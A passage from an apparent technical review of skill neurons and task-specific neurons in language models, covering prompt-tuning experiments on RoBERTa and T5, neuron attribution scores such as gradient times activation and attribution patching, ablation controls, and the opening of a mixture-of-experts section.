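Tweet is the exception, with the top two neurons scoring 14 points below the whole model. This gap looks more serious when both are compared with an untrained copy of RoBERTa, which scored 48.3% on Tweet in all five trials, probably because the classifier gave every tweet the most common label. The top two neurons beat that baseline by 7.7 points, while the whole model beats it by 21.7.

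### Whether the model relies on these neurons

To test whether RoBERTa needs its skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of more and more neurons, starting with the most predictive. They then compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from adding noise to neurons in random order. On all seven tasks, noise in the skill neurons reduced accuracy more. Because the experiment disturbs whole groups, it shows that the top-ranked neurons matter collectively, but not whether RoBERTa needs the particular neuron that scores 91.6% on SST-2.

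They then disturbed neurons using rankings from other tasks. On Tweet, disturbing the top-ranked neurons for SST-2 or IMDB, the other two sentiment tasks, lowered accuracy much more than disturbing those for tasks about topics or relations between sentences. To compare all pairs of tasks, they measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for disturbing neurons in the source task's order and one for disturbing them in random order. The area was larger when the two tasks were of the same type. They report it as a z-score, which subtracts the average over source tasks and divides by the standard deviation. The z-scores show which source tasks have the largest effect but not how much accuracy changes, so a consistent difference of half a point could look the same as one of 20 points.

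The neuron rankings show the same grouping. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings put the neurons in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was clearly higher between tasks of the same type than between tasks of different types, and this difference grew from the lower layers to the upper ones. Both results support the view that skill neurons are specific to a type of task. Neither shows that a neuron serves SST-2 but not IMDB, which would be surprising because both tasks classify sentiment.

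Skill neurons might also help predict whether a prompt tuned for one task will work on another. An existing indicator compares which neurons each task's prompt activates. Restricting it to the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task raised its correlation with actual transfer from 0.53 to 0.71.

A simpler explanation, that the neurons only prepare the model to output a particular word and don't track the task, is unlikely to account for the ranking as a whole. Wang and colleagues tuned prompts with random words in place of "Positive" and "Negative", and the rankings from five such words had an average correlation of 0.87. But the correlation covers thousands of neurons in the middle and at the bottom of the list, so the top few could still change with the label word.

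They have weaker evidence against another explanation, that skill neurons merely respond to telling words in the input. They list the words most and least associated with the top SST-2 neuron and conclude that these words do not convey sentiment. But the ten words whose embeddings point furthest away from the neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which would all fit in a bad review. For the top MNLI neuron, the words with the lowest average activation include "ruin", "screwed" and "spite". At least some of these neurons seem to favor positive or negative words, which could help on a sentiment task without any deeper skill.

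### Whether pretraining creates them

Wang and colleagues argue that prompt tuning only reveals neurons that already had a role in the task. Tuning leaves the neurons' weights as pretraining set them, but it changes their inputs, so a tuned prompt could instead send information about the label to a neuron that had nothing to do with the task before.

Their first argument uses untuned prompts, either random vectors or ordinary text. The table gives the top neurons' accuracy in each condition.

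| Task | Untrained model, random prompt | Pretrained, random prompt | Pretrained, written prompt | Pretrained, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| IMDB | 58.0% | 76.7% | 75.1% | 92.0% |
| Tweet | 48.3% | 48.2% | 48.6% | 56.0% |
| MNLI | 32.2% | 39.8% | 40.5% | 74.7% |
| QNLI | 54.3% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| AG News | 62.7% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| DBpedia | 60.9% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

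Only pretraining differs between the first two columns. The evidence that pretraining produces skill neurons is very strong for topics, where it alone raises the best neuron's accuracy from about 60% to 96% or more. It also accounts for a good part of the final accuracy on film reviews and QNLI. But on MNLI, pretraining adds less than 8 points, and tuning the prompt adds another 35. On Tweet, untuned prompts do no better than the untrained model, so this experiment gives no sign that pretraining had produced neurons for the task.

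The accuracies also don't show whether the same neurons rank highest with and without tuning. If the top neurons for SST-2 differ between a random prompt and a tuned prompt, tuning has done more than reveal existing skill neurons.

The second argument addresses that worry better. Wang and colleagues also adapted RoBERTa to the same tasks with adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted between the existing parts of the model, and with BitFit, which trains only the biases. Neither method changes the neurons' pretrained input and output weights. Adding noise to the neurons that prompt tuning had identified also hurt these models more than adding noise to random neurons, and the damage was again greater when the neurons had been identified on a task of the same type. The three methods have little in common but rely on overlapping sets of neurons, which would be unlikely if each method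 assigned the neurons' roles from scratch.

The difference between 52.8% and 91.6% on SST-2 mixes the effect of pretraining with the effect of tuning. Measuring how far tuning alone would get requires an untrained model with a tuned prompt, and that comparison is missing. It is worth running because Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found that a soft prompt could turn even a small, untrained transformer into a good predictor of coin flips. Predicting a biased coin is far easier than judging whether one sentence implies another, though, and they found limits even with coins. A soft prompt could adapt a pretrained network to a single coin with a known bias, but not to a mixture of two coins.

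Most plausibly, pretraining creates most of what the method finds for topics and for sentiment in reviews, and the prompt contributes much more for MNLI and Tweet. Following the neurons during pretraining, as later work does with groups of neurons, would test this directly.

### Keeping only the top 2%

Noise tests measure whether a task needs its skill neurons. Wang and colleagues used pruning to examine whether those neurons are also sufficient, meaning that the model can still do the task when only they respond to the input. In the top nine of RoBERTa's 12 layers, they let the top 2% of skill neurons work normally and fixed the other 98% at their baseline activations, a form of mean ablation. Each fixed neuron contributes a constant, which can be added to the layer's bias, so the neuron's weights can be removed. This cut the model to 66.6% of its original parameters.

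They then tuned prompts on the pruned model. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points on MNLI, 4.7 on QNLI, 4.0 on IMDB, 2.5 on SST-2, 1.0 on Tweet and 0.7 on DBpedia, and rose by a point on AG News.

The pruned layers have an average of about 61 working neurons each instead of 3,072, so such small losses are striking. On Tweet, two neurons had recovered only about a third of the model's advantage, but a few hundred recover nearly all of it. Tweet sentiment seems to be spread over more neurons than film review sentiment, but still over a small share of the total.

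This result doesn't show that 2% of the neurons hold the skill. The pruned model keeps all of its attention and its three lowest layers, which contain more than 9,000 neurons. Its prompts are also new, so training could route information around the removed neurons. And Wang and colleagues don't compare their choice with a random 2%. If a model with 61 random neurons per layer and a freshly tuned prompt also scored 87% on SST-2, the ranking would have contributed little to that score.

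### Information that the model does not use

Predictivity depends only on whether a neuron's activation is above or below the baseline, not on how far. A neuron whose activation is 0.010 on every favorable review and 0.011 on every unfavorable one would have a predictivity of 100%. Yet that difference in activation would change the residual stream by only a thousandth of the neuron's output vector, which may well have no effect on later layers. Predictivity also does not measure the size or direction of that output vector.

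Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that a model can encode information without using it. They studied single entries of the vectors in a multilingual version of BERT, which are not feed-forward neurons, and ranked them by how much they revealed about grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. They then shifted the top entries toward values typical of another label, for instance from singular to plural, and checked whether the model's output word changed only in number.

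One of their rankings chose entries greedily by how well a statistical classifier could predict the property from them. Another ranked entries by the difference between their average values for each label. The classifier predicted the property more accurately, especially with few entries, but the simple ranking was usually better at finding entries that the model used. For Spanish number in the last layer, shifting 80 entries from the simple ranking changed the word as intended in 40% of cases, while shifting 140 from the greedy ranking did so in 16%. Predictivity falls somewhere between the two, since it involves no trained classifier, like the simple ranking, but ignores how large the difference between the labels is.

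Setting entries to zero was much less informative than shifting them. In most of their tests, Antverg and Belinkov could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 entries without affecting the output. A weak ablation effect may therefore be due to the choice of intervention as much as to the unit's role.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared the two kinds of ranking in five recent models. The task was to copy a domain name or an internet address from a record in the prompt. The units were again single dimensions of an attention head's output rather than feed-forward neurons. They ranked the units once by how informative the activation was about whether the prompt asked for such information, and once by how much zeroing the unit lowered the probability of the right answer. The two rankings had the same top unit in only one of the five models. On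 records from an independent source, detectors built on one unit did worse than chance in three of the five models, while those built on whole heads still worked well.

The noise tests by Wang and colleagues partly address this objection because they intervene on the model and find an effect. They show this effect only for the top-ranked skill neurons as a group, so a claim about any individual neuron would need its own intervention.

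### Selective units in image networks

Some older results on image classifiers seem to contradict the noise tests. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of images, using

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favorite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. Ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating unselective ones. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for small color photographs it was −0.428, so the selective units there mattered less than the others.

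Wang and colleagues reply in an appendix that the disagreement comes from the definition of selectivity, since the two studies measure different things. When they ranked RoBERTa's neurons by this selectivity index and added noise in that order, it did no more damage than adding noise to random neurons. Ranking by predictivity did find important neurons on every task.

One weakness of that reply is that the index was designed for ReLU networks, where activations are never negative and the index lies between 0 and 1. RoBERTa uses GELU, whose outputs can be slightly negative. If a neuron's averages are 0.05 and −0.04, the index is 0.09 divided by 0.01, or 9, so a nearly inactive neuron can rank at the top. Wang and colleagues mention no correction for this. Unless they made one, the poor result may come from the index breaking down on RoBERTa.

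The other weakness is that the image study had already repeated its ablations with a second measure, mutual information, which captures any kind of dependence between a unit's activation and the class. With two classes, this is close to predictivity. Mutual information was also generally a poor guide to a unit's importance, though it did somewhat better in the earliest and latest layers of one network. The use of a different score therefore can't be the whole explanation.

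The ablation method is a better candidate explanation. The image study compared selectivity with the damage from removing one unit at a time, which understates the role of units that can replace one another. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites this redundancy as a reason for caution and notes that a study that removed several units together found signs that selectivity helps. Wang and colleagues also perturbed many neurons at once. Timing may matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units are important for learning early in training. The two bodies of work are compatible if skill neurons are individually redundant but important as a group.

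### A second model, and misleading inputs

Wang and colleagues tested the method only on English classification tasks, and only in RoBERTa-base. Ackermann and Ohmer repeated the search in RoBERTa-base and extended it to T5-base, using eight two-label datasets that covered sentiment, paraphrases, ethical judgments and QNLI. T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The method covers only the encoder because it needs activations at the prompt tokens.

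Ackermann and Ohmer found a few highly predictive neurons for every dataset in both RoBERTa and T5. In RoBERTa the best ones roughly matched the accuracy of the whole model, and in T5 they matched it or fell slightly short. Neuron rankings again agreed more between tasks of the same type than between tasks of different types. They set activations to zero instead of adding noise, because T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's and the same noise would have disturbed T5 less. In both models, zeroing the top 1% to 15% of skill neurons reduced accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random neurons.

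Random neurons are a weak control for T5. T5's activations are so sparse that most randomly chosen neurons would have been at zero anyway, and zeroing them hardly affected the model. A fairer comparison would have used random neurons that are active as often as the skill neurons.

Ackermann and Ohmer mainly wanted to know what happens to skill neurons when someone alters the input to mislead the model. Adversarial GLUE contains such inputs, altered with typos, synonyms or distracting additions that leave the right answer unchanged. They used the prompts tuned on the ordinary versions of three tasks. In QQP, the one not yet described, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

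| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1% | 37.2% | 88.7% | 59.2% |
| QNLI | 90.4% | 45.1% | 92.4% | 60.1% |
| SST-2 | 98.7% | 45.3% | 94.0% | 45.4% |

Ackermann and Ohmer then ranked the neurons again on the adversarial inputs. The new rankings resembled the ordinary ones in T5, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.84, but not in RoBERTa, where the correlations were between −0.01 and 0.07. On adversarial QQP and QNLI, zeroing the ordinary skill neurons also hurt T5 more than zeroing random neurons did, but this was not true of RoBERTa. They suggest that a model may resist misleading inputs better if it keeps using the same skill neurons.

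The results support this only weakly. T5's rankings were also stable on SST-2, yet it did no better than RoBERTa there. Its 59.2% on adversarial QQP is about what a model would get by always choosing the more common answer, which makes up 59% of that set. T5 clearly held up better only on QNLI. Ackermann and Ohmer also name two other reasons for the difference. The attacks in Adversarial GLUE were designed against models based on BERT and RoBERTa, which gave T5 an advantage. Neurons that are always inactive also land at the bottom of every ranking, which raises all of T5's correlations, although the contrast with RoBERTa remained after they adjusted for this. The ablation result for RoBERTa is hard to interpret in any case, because the model already scored below chance on those inputs and so had no measurable skill for ablation to remove.

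### From class labels to other measures

Many tasks that current models do, such as writing an answer or working through a calculation, don't come with two labels. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the label with an auxiliary metric, which can be any number computed for each example. The metric can mark which skill an example requires, or it can be the model's own loss, which is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability.

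They tuned 20-token prompts for a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5. Each position in this model can attend only to earlier ones, so the soft prompt has to come after the question. For every neuron and prompt token, they computed the Pearson correlation between activation and helper metric over the validation set. This correlation is 1 or −1 when the points lie on a straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. They kept the neurons with the largest absolute correlations, then read the examples on which those neurons were most and least active. When the metric is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, the procedure is nearly equivalent to the original method, except that correlation accounts for how far an activation is from its average.

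Zhao and colleagues tried three metrics:

- GPT-4 wrote questions and answers that called for either spatial reasoning or a metaphor, and the metric recorded which. The ten best neurons had absolute correlations of at least 0.83.
- HANS is a test of whether models judge implication by shortcuts, such as assuming that "the judge saw the lawyer" implies "the lawyer saw the judge" because the words are the same. The metric recorded whether an example targeted this word-overlap shortcut. The ten best neurons reached 0.43.
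- For multiple-choice arithmetic, the metric was the model's loss, so the search used no label for any skill. The ten best neurons reached 0.93.

The most interesting result is in arithmetic, where the ten problems on which the selected neuron was least active were all multiplications whose last digit alone gives away the answer. In one, 56,510 times 52,373, the product must end in 0, and 2,959,598,230 is the only choice that does. When Zhao and colleagues divided the problems by whether this shortcut works, the neuron's activations separated clearly into two groups. They had not known of the shortcut beforehand, so the method can suggest hypotheses that researchers had not thought to test.

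Correlation alone can't confirm these interpretations. Questions about spatial reasoning contain words like "left" and "table", so a neuron that separates them from metaphors may be responding to vocabulary. The arithmetic neuron's activation may reflect how easy a problem is, for whatever reason, without the neuron helping to check the last digit. Zhao and colleagues describe their findings as correlational and leave the causal tests to later work. If the arithmetic neuron takes part in the shortcut, ablating it should raise the loss on multiplications where the last digit is enough to identify the answer, and change little on those where several choices end in the same digit.

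## Scoring neurons for tasks in larger generative models

For tasks without class labels, such as summarizing an article, studies of larger models rank neurons by how active they are during the task or by how much they affect the model's output. The choice of score can determine which task neurons a study finds, and sometimes whether it finds any.

### Scores based on activity

The simplest score counts how often a neuron is active. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, use it to find neurons for particular human languages, and the same calculation works for tasks. Let $p_t$ be the share of task $t$'s tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each $p_t$ by the sum over all tasks gives proportions $q_t$, and the score is their entropy:

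$$q_t = \frac{p_t}{\sum_s p_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

The entropy is low when the neuron is active mainly on one task. A neuron that is active on 60% of the tokens in translation, 10% in summarization and 10% in arithmetic has an entropy of 1.06 bits, while equal activity on all three would give 1.58. But a neuron active on 0.06%, 0.01% and 0.01% of tokens has the same entropy as the first, so researchers have to set a minimum activation frequency. The calculation needs only sample texts for each task, without correct answers.

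Frequency ignores how large the activation is and how long the neuron's output vector is. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, include both in a magnitude score:

$$C_i = \frac{|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_j |a_j|\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $v_i$ is its output weight vector, and the sum covers all neurons in the layer.

Both scores typically err by ranking a neuron high for activity that has no bearing on the answer. Counting only positive activations introduces a second error. Wang, Haddow and colleagues gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, the same inputs in ten languages and called a neuron non-activated if its activation was zero or negative in all ten. On XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, 76.7% of neurons were non-activated. Zeroing them lowered English accuracy from 53.8% to 36.6%, about as much as zeroing a random 75%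 of all neurons. The drop must come from removing negative activations, which a frequency count treats as inactivity.

They also sorted neurons by whether they were active in all ten languages, some, one or none. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category on every example of a task, but this was a strict test. One task had 348 examples, so a neuron with a 99% chance of staying in its category on each example would have only a 3% chance of doing so on all of them. Still, the result is a reason to check how much a neuron varies within a task before relying on its average.

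A different kind of score measures how far a neuron's output points toward the right answer. If $e_r$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the score of answer token $r$, then the neuron's direct contribution to that score is

$$E_i = e_r \cdot a_i v_i$$

A negative value means that the neuron lowers the answer's score. The formula ignores everything that happens in later layers. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that most methods of this type find only "value neurons", which contribute directly to the prediction, and proposes a separate search for the "query neurons" that activate them.

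### Gradient times activation

A gradient does include the later layers. It gives the rate at which the loss $L$ changes as one activation changes, with everything downstream responding. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, use it to estimate what would happen if a neuron's activation $a$ became zero. Treating the loss as a straight line between the two points gives

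$$L(0) \approx L(a) - a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{score} = \left| a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \right|$$

If the activation is 2 and the slope of the loss is −0.3, zeroing the neuron should raise the loss by 0.6. The method needs inputs with reference answers, which can be any length. Scoring every neuron in the model takes one forward and one backward pass per example, whereas ablating the neurons one by one would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

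The score's typical error comes from its linear approximation. Leng and Xiong drop the higher-order terms of the expansion because they take the higher derivatives of the activation function to be close to zero. But the loss depends on the activation through all the later layers and the final conversion to probabilities, which can be strongly nonlinear. Suppose the probability of the right answer is $1/(1+e^{-a})$ and the activation is 5. The probability is then 99.3% and the slope is only 0.0066, so the estimated drop is 3.3 percentage points, but zeroing the neuron actually lowers the probability to 50%. The score can therefore miss important neurons on examples where the model is already confident.

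Integrated gradients, the method that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, reduce this error by averaging the slope at $m$ points between zero and the actual activation. For an output $F$, such as the probability of the right answer,

$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{a}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\left(\frac{k a}{m}\right)$$

With enough steps, this gives the correct drop of 49 points in the example, but it is much slower. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* reports an average of 19.3 seconds for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.15 seconds for a plain gradient.

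### Attribution patching on minimal pairs

Attribution patching replaces the zero with the neuron's activation on a contrasting input. Take the pair "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and let $M$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If the neuron's activation is $a$ on the first input and $a'$ on the second, the estimated effect of swapping in the second value is

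$$\Delta M \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

with the slope taken on the first input. Gradient times activation is the special case in which $a'$ is zero, apart from the sign.

This score requires pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect and usually have the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart. Such pairs are easy to write for verb agreement but hard to write for summarization. The error from the linear approximation remains, and poorly matched pairs add another: if the two inputs also differ in topic, the score will pick up neurons that respond to the topic.

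### The empirical gradient

*Neuron Empirical Gradient* starts from direct measurements. The experiments shift one neuron's activation by up to 2 in either direction, record the change in the probability $P$ of the right answer, and fit a straight line through the results. The slope $g$ of that line is the empirical gradient:

$$P(a + \delta) - P(a) \approx g\,\delta$$

In six of the seven models tested, at least 92% of the sampled neurons gave nearly straight lines. In Qwen2.5 7B only 65% did. Measuring every neuron this way would take far too many runs, so the paper introduces an estimate called NeurGrad:

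$$\hat{g} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\,\operatorname{sign}(a)$$

NeurGrad's correlation with the measured slopes was 0.81 in Llama 2 7B and 0.59 in the Qwen model, compared with 0.30 and 0.10 for the plain gradient.

The sign correction in this formula is puzzling because the slope of a smooth curve is just its gradient, and the paper's own explanation of why the lines are straight relies on this too. The correction would make sense if a positive shift in the experiments moved an activation away from zero rather than upward, but the paper does not describe the shifts that way. NeurGrad and the plain gradient give the same ranking by absolute value, so the correction doesn't matter there.

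Because NeurGrad ignores the size of the activation, it typically errs by ranking neurons with steep slopes and near-zero activations too high, although removing them would change almost nothing. Slopes measured one neuron at a time also become less reliable when many neurons shift together. For shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation between predicted and actual changes declined as the group grew, but was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons.

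The method needs prompts with one-token answers. Classifiers built on the gradients kept nearly all their accuracy when the instructions or worked examples in the prompt changed, but lost much of it when the answer tokens changed. Whether gradients or activations work better depends on the task. In Llama 2 7B, classifiers built on gradients were more accurate on commonsense questions (63.9% to 61.3%), but those built on activations were more accurate on news topics (84.9% to 70.2%).

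### How two scores can disagree about a neuron

A hypothetical neuron, A, pushes the model toward "are" whatever the noun is. Its activation is 4.0 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 3.9 after "The key to the cabinet". A second neuron, B, has much smaller activations, but they depend on whether the noun is plural. Both neurons have output vectors of length 1, and the gradient scores use $M$ as the output.

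| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on "keys" | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Activation on "key" | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| Slope of $M$ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Magnitude (before dividing by the layer's total) | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times activation | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Attribution patching | −0.05 | −0.8 |
| NeurGrad | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Gradient times activation ranks A far above B, and attribution patching ranks it far below. Both estimates are correct, because zeroing A would lower the model's preference for "are" by 2.0 units, but swapping in A's activation from the singular sentence would barely change it, since A carries hardly any information about number. A study could therefore call A an agreement neuron if it reported only the first score, and would probably never mention A if it reported only the second.

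### Disabling and training the top 10%

Leng and Xiong applied gradient times activation to Llama 2 7B and Bloom-7B1 on six classification datasets and six generation datasets. The generation tasks included summarizing news and writing questions. This range of tasks is broader than in the earlier *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024), which used multiple-choice datasets with single-token labels, according to *Neuron Empirical Gradient*.

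For each task, Leng and Xiong selected the top 10% of neurons, or about 35,000 in Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on many tasks and then disabled these neurons. In another, they started from the original model and fine-tuned only these neurons. The table gives averages for Llama 2 7B. Classification scores are accuracies, and generation scores are Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference text's word sequence the model reproduces.

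| Condition | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, nothing disabled | 87.7 | 45.6 |
| Random 10% disabled | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| Task's top 10% disabled | 76.0 | 32.0 |
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Only a random 10% fine-tuned | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| Only the task's top 10% fine-tuned | 83.2 | 37.0 |

Li and Subramani's formula gives the task neurons a necessity of 0.10 for classification and 0.23 for generation. Bloom-7B1 gave similar results. Disabling one task's neurons also reduced performance on that task more than on the others, so the effect is at least partly specific. But the model kept most of what it had learned in fine-tuning. Llama still scored 73.3% on MNLI with its top 10% of neurons disabled, compared with 35.3% before fine-tuning.

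The fine-tuning result looks stronger, with a 28-point gap between task neurons and random ones on classification. Training the random neurons had surprisingly little effect. MNLI accuracy went from 35.3% to 34.7%, even though these neurons contain hundreds of millions of weights and prompt tuning can work well with a tiny fraction as many trained parameters.

An experiment in Leng and Xiong's appendix adds to the doubt. They trained 10% of the neurons on three classification tasks, tested the model on three others, and varied how many of the trained neurons were among the test tasks' own top neurons. Raising this overlap from 10% to 100% increased the average test score only from 80.2% to 82.2%. A random sample's overlap would be near the low end of that range, yet the random control in the main experiment averaged 54.3% on the same test tasks. The setups differ, and the neurons outside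 the overlap may have been important for the training tasks. Even so, the choice of neurons probably accounts for much less than the 28-point difference between 54.3% and 82.2%.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

Leng and Xiong take the absolute value, which mixes neurons that support the right answer with neurons that work against it. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign. Its method, NeuronLLM, works on four-option multiple-choice questions.

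1. Ask each of five sample questions three times with the options in a different order, so that a lucky guess counts for less.
2. Compute integrated gradients for every feed-forward neuron. The output $F$ is the probability of the correct letter relative to the other three letters, so a neuron that raises all four equally scores about zero.
3. For each question, add up the three scores and keep the 5,000 highest and 5,000 lowest neurons.
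4. Discard any neuron that is among the highest for one question and the lowest for another.
5. Add up the scores over the questions. The top 100 neurons are "good" and the bottom 100 are "bad".

Li, Pang and colleagues zeroed good neurons and doubled the activations of bad ones to degrade performance on each task. They always changed 100 neurons in total, which is 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in the two 7-billion-parameter models and 0.02% in Llama 2 13B. The tasks were naming the type of an entity, identifying phrases, classifying sentiment and answering commonsense questions. The table gives the average fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

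| Model | 100 neurons chosen for the task | 100 neurons shared between tasks | 100 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 38.5% | No fall |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 54.2% | 53.0% | No fall |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.0% | 14.5% | 0.4% |

Changing the 100 neurons with the highest activations had almost no effect either, in line with what Dai and colleagues found in BERT. Reversing the intervention by doubling good neurons and zeroing bad ones improved accuracy by an average of 9.2% to 22.8%. Zeroing good neurons alone lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 42.1%, and doubling bad neurons alone lowered it by 44.6%, so both groups affect the answers.

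It is less clear whether these neurons hold a task's skill. The shared neurons in the middle column are those that NeuronLLM selected for more than one task, and intervening on them in Baichuan lowered accuracy nearly as much as intervening on the neurons chosen for each task. All four tasks require the model to answer with a letter, so many of the neurons may serve that format. The results in Llama 2 7B fit this reading, since three tasks started between 43% and 60% and all ended at about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Sentiment fell to about 19%, below chance, which suggests that the intervention pushed the model toward wrong answers as well as removing information. When Li, Pang and colleagues excluded the shared neurons, intervening on the rest affected mainly the task they were chosen for.

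The choice of output used to score neurons made a large difference. An older method tested alongside NeuronLLM also uses integrated gradients, but on the probability of the correct answer among all tokens in the vocabulary. Intervening on its top 100 neurons lowered accuracy in Llama 2 13B by 4.0%, compared with 22.8% for NeuronLLM's good neurons alone. The older method can give a high score to a neuron that raises the probability of every answer letter without favoring the correct one.

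### One audit of 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how much such findings depend on the score. They examined 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, they looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English. They ranked neurons by the average absolute value of gradient times activation on 32 sentences per language, zeroed the top fraction, and measured the rise in loss on 12 other sentences per language.

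Removing the Chinese neurons hurt performance on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, average surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the tokens, rose by 10.7 units for a Chinese sentence and 0.5 for an English one. Removing the English neurons hurt performance on English significantly more than on Chinese in only five models.

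Wu and colleagues then repeated the test in nine models, ranking neurons by the difference in their activation between the two languages. Chinese and English neurons were now each significant in seven of the nine models. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, but the counts are equal, so the asymmetry disappeared. A researcher who used only the first score would conclude that Chinese has dedicated neurons and English mostly does not, whereas the two languages look alike under the second score.

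Part of the original asymmetry may be unrelated to which neurons were removed. If almost any damage raises the loss on Chinese more than on English, removing English neurons will seem unspecific. Adding the two differences cancels this out, because the sum is positive only if, averaged over both languages, removing a language's own neurons raises its loss more than removing the other language's neurons. The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. This is good evidence that every model has some language-specific neurons, but the evidence about which language has more of them is much weaker.

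The same audit gives a second example, using neurons that respond to numbers. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a straight line fit their activation across the numbers 1 to 40, every top neuron rose or fell steadily with the number. When they used a score that also allows curves, some of the top neurons peaked at a middle value, up to 43% of them in one model. A linear score can't rank such neurons highly, so their absence from the first list isn't evidence that the model lacks them.

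### Controls for a reliable ranking

The most basic control is to choose neurons on one set of examples and measure them on another. Llama 2 7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons. If their scores for a task varied only by chance, the best one would still be expected to lie more than four standard deviations above the average. Wu and colleagues measured this effect for neurons that respond to a single concept, such as Paris. Their measure, $d'$, is the difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the concept, divided by the typical spread. In a representative model, $d'$ was about 6 on the sentences used for selection and about 2 on new ones. They say it roughly halved, but these figures imply a drop of two thirds. For several concepts, $d'$ on new sentences was below what they found for made-up concepts.

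Every other choice needs held-out data too. Li, Pang and colleagues selected neurons on five questions and tested them on 100 others, but they tried eleven mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the one that did best on the test. This probably inflates their results somewhat, although random neurons had the same advantage and still had almost no effect.

Random control sets should match the task neurons in number, layer, and typical activation. In BLOOMZ, zeroing a random 25% of neurons lowered English accuracy on XNLI only from 53.8% to 52.6%. Zeroing the 9.9% that were active in all ten languages lowered it to 16.7%, about half the accuracy of guessing, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. As in Ackermann and Ohmer's T5 experiments, unmatched random neurons are therefore too weak a control for a ranking that favors strongly active ones. Repeating the random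 draw several times would also show how much the control results vary.

A second score is a useful check only if it estimates the same effect as the first. Gradient times activation and attribution patching estimate different effects, so they should disagree about neuron A, and that disagreement doesn't suggest an error. To check a ranking by gradient times activation, researchers can compute integrated gradients or ablate the top few hundred neurons one at a time, since all three methods estimate the effect of setting an activation to zero. If the rankings differ widely, the linear approximation behind gradient times activation has probably failed. Methods that search for whole circuits need the same kind of check.

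## Groups of neurons with a shared function and when they form in training

The scores described so far rank neurons one at a time, but the largest ablation effects came from disabling many neurons together. This may be because neurons with the same function form groups that work as units. A layer of 3,072 neurons has too many possible groupings to test them all, so researchers have used the divisions in mixture-of-experts models, which split each feed-forward layer into groups of neurons called experts.

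### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer consists of several feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. From the token's vector $x$, the router computes a probability $p_i$ for every expert. If $K$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

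$$y = \sum_{i \in K} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model with an architecture similar to T5's, selects one expert per token. OLMoE, an open model from 2024, selects 8 of 64 experts per token in each layer. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. Because the unselected experts are not run, a model can have many more parameters without using more computation per token.

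Ordinary training doesn't assign topics or tasks to experts. It does add a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise the router might send nearly everything to a few experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give the penalty as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, P_i$$

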